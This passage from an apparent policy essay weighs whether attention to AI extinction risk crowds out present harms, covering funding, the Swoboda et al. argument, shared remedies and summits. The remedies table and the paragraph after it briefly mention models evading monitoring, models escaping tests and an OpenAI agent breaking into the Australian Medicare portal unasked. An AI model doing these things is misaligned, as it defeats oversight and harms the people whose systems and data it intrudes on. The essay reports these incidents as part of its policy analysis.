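President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. President Trump cancelled it. According to Huamani, in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, he signed an order in early June 2026 that set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. White House policy therefore addressed frontier models again, but the work on discrimination did not resume. Attention to extinction risk probably did not displace that work. The administration had objected to much of it on political grounds and would probably have dropped it anyway.

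The evidence on funding is thin and mainly covers 2023. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten foundations had initially committed $200 million to protecting workers' rights, preventing discrimination and related aims. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, so the yearly amount rose just after extinction risk became front-page news. These donors were mostly different from those who fund research on extinction. Foundations that would never have funded both causes are unlikely to have moved money from one to the other.

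### Does the argument hold up?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' case as a formal argument. The first premise is that extinction talk has four effects: investors put more money into AI, executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves, companies direct discussion towards the future, and politicians write bills about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The paper examines whether each effect happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

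The strongest objections dispute whether talk of extinction risk caused the effects attributed to it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in policy on their own industries, and they usually played down the risks. Politicians also kept legislating on present harms. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

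Other parts of their case are weaker. They mention Google's withdrawal of a Gemini feature that had generated historically inaccurate pictures as evidence that companies take present harms seriously, but a company that fixes an embarrassing product may still lobby against a law on biased software. They also cite search data and grants to show that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. But interest in almost everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT's release, and present harms might have received more of it without competition from extinction risk.

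One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked the "Stochastic Parrots" statement. The paper concedes that attention to existential risk could cause some distraction, though not necessarily much, and concludes that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported". That is a fair description of the evidence so far, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong.

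Price asks instead whether anyone can safely ignore the danger. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people may ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he takes this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. One objection is that people could then demand endless precautions by imagining a big enough disaster. He answers that leading researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

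His principle is a good reply to *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about doomsday, but a committee chair can't use it to decide how many of ten hearings to spend on extinction risk. A risk can deserve serious attention and still get too much, particularly if nobody knows what another hearing would achieve.

### Which remedies serve both, and where do they conflict?

The two concerns would compete less if the same laws dealt with both. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how present harms can also make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe official information would cope badly with an engineered pandemic.

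Several remedies that witnesses have requested since 2023 can apply to both, but their details differ.

| Remedy | Against present harms | Against frontier risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compare how hiring software treats men and women | Test whether a model evades monitoring | Auditors need different skills and data |
| Incident reports | Record wrongful arrests and leaks of personal data | Record models that escape from tests | A high threshold excludes most present harms |
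| Liability | Lets a person sue over an unfair refusal | Makes developers pay for large accidents | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects staff who reveal misuse of data | Protects staff who reveal failed safety tests | A law may protect reports about only one kind of harm |

When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, it was both a breach of a government website, which privacy regulators already understand, and a case of an agent doing something nobody had asked it to do. A single duty to report such incidents would serve people worried about either problem. But a reporting duty that began only at SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe would not cover an arrest based on a faulty face match. Thresholds based on computing power leave a similar gap, because a small program that rejects job applicants falls far below them.

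Some remedies conflict. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers want developers to disclose the architecture of their models, while people who fear misuse want to keep some technical details from rivals and criminals. A company that looks for customers trying to build biological weapons has to monitor customers' conversations, which reduces their privacy. Strict licences could reduce the number of firms that build dangerous systems, and so increase the concentration of power that the same researchers object to. In a more technical example from Swoboda and colleagues, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort on removing prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about loss of control may consider that work useless for preventing it.

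Omaar told the eighth Insight Forum that dogmatic narratives should not "drown out pragmatic discussions". She proposed a separate institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), watch for its arrival and prepare a response. This would leave other regulators free to deal with discrimination and fraud. But the institute would be a poor place to develop shared remedies, and by watching for AGI it could miss agents that cause serious trouble well before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

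### Did growth and competition displace both?

The history of the summits suggests that extinction risk and present harms lost attention together. The Bletchley declaration covered both catastrophic risk and present harms, while the New Delhi declaration contained almost nothing on either. If attention to extinction risk had been displacing attention to present harms, those harms should have regained some attention when extinction disappeared from the agenda.

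Investment and wider access received the attention instead. CEPA describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power, and lists simpler rules and faster adoption among Europe's responses to falling behind. Four summits are too few to prove a cause, especially as the hosts and the American government also changed, but they are evidence against the idea that the two kinds of risk compete mainly with each other for attention.

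In 2025, members of Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, supported a moratorium and reported that many lawmakers were increasingly worried about rules from Europe and the states. Such a ban, proposed in the name of innovation, could have blocked state laws on both biased software and frontier models, so people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone had good reason to oppose it together. The Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

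Some politicians already combine the two concerns. After the midterms, Bernie Sanders told NPR that people fear for their jobs, their privacy and their children's mental health, and that he also wants to ban superintelligence (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Yvette Clarke of New York, who introduced the House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, wants rules on how AI companies use people's data. She hopes for Republican votes, which she will need because President Trump can veto her bill, as he can a ban on superintelligence.
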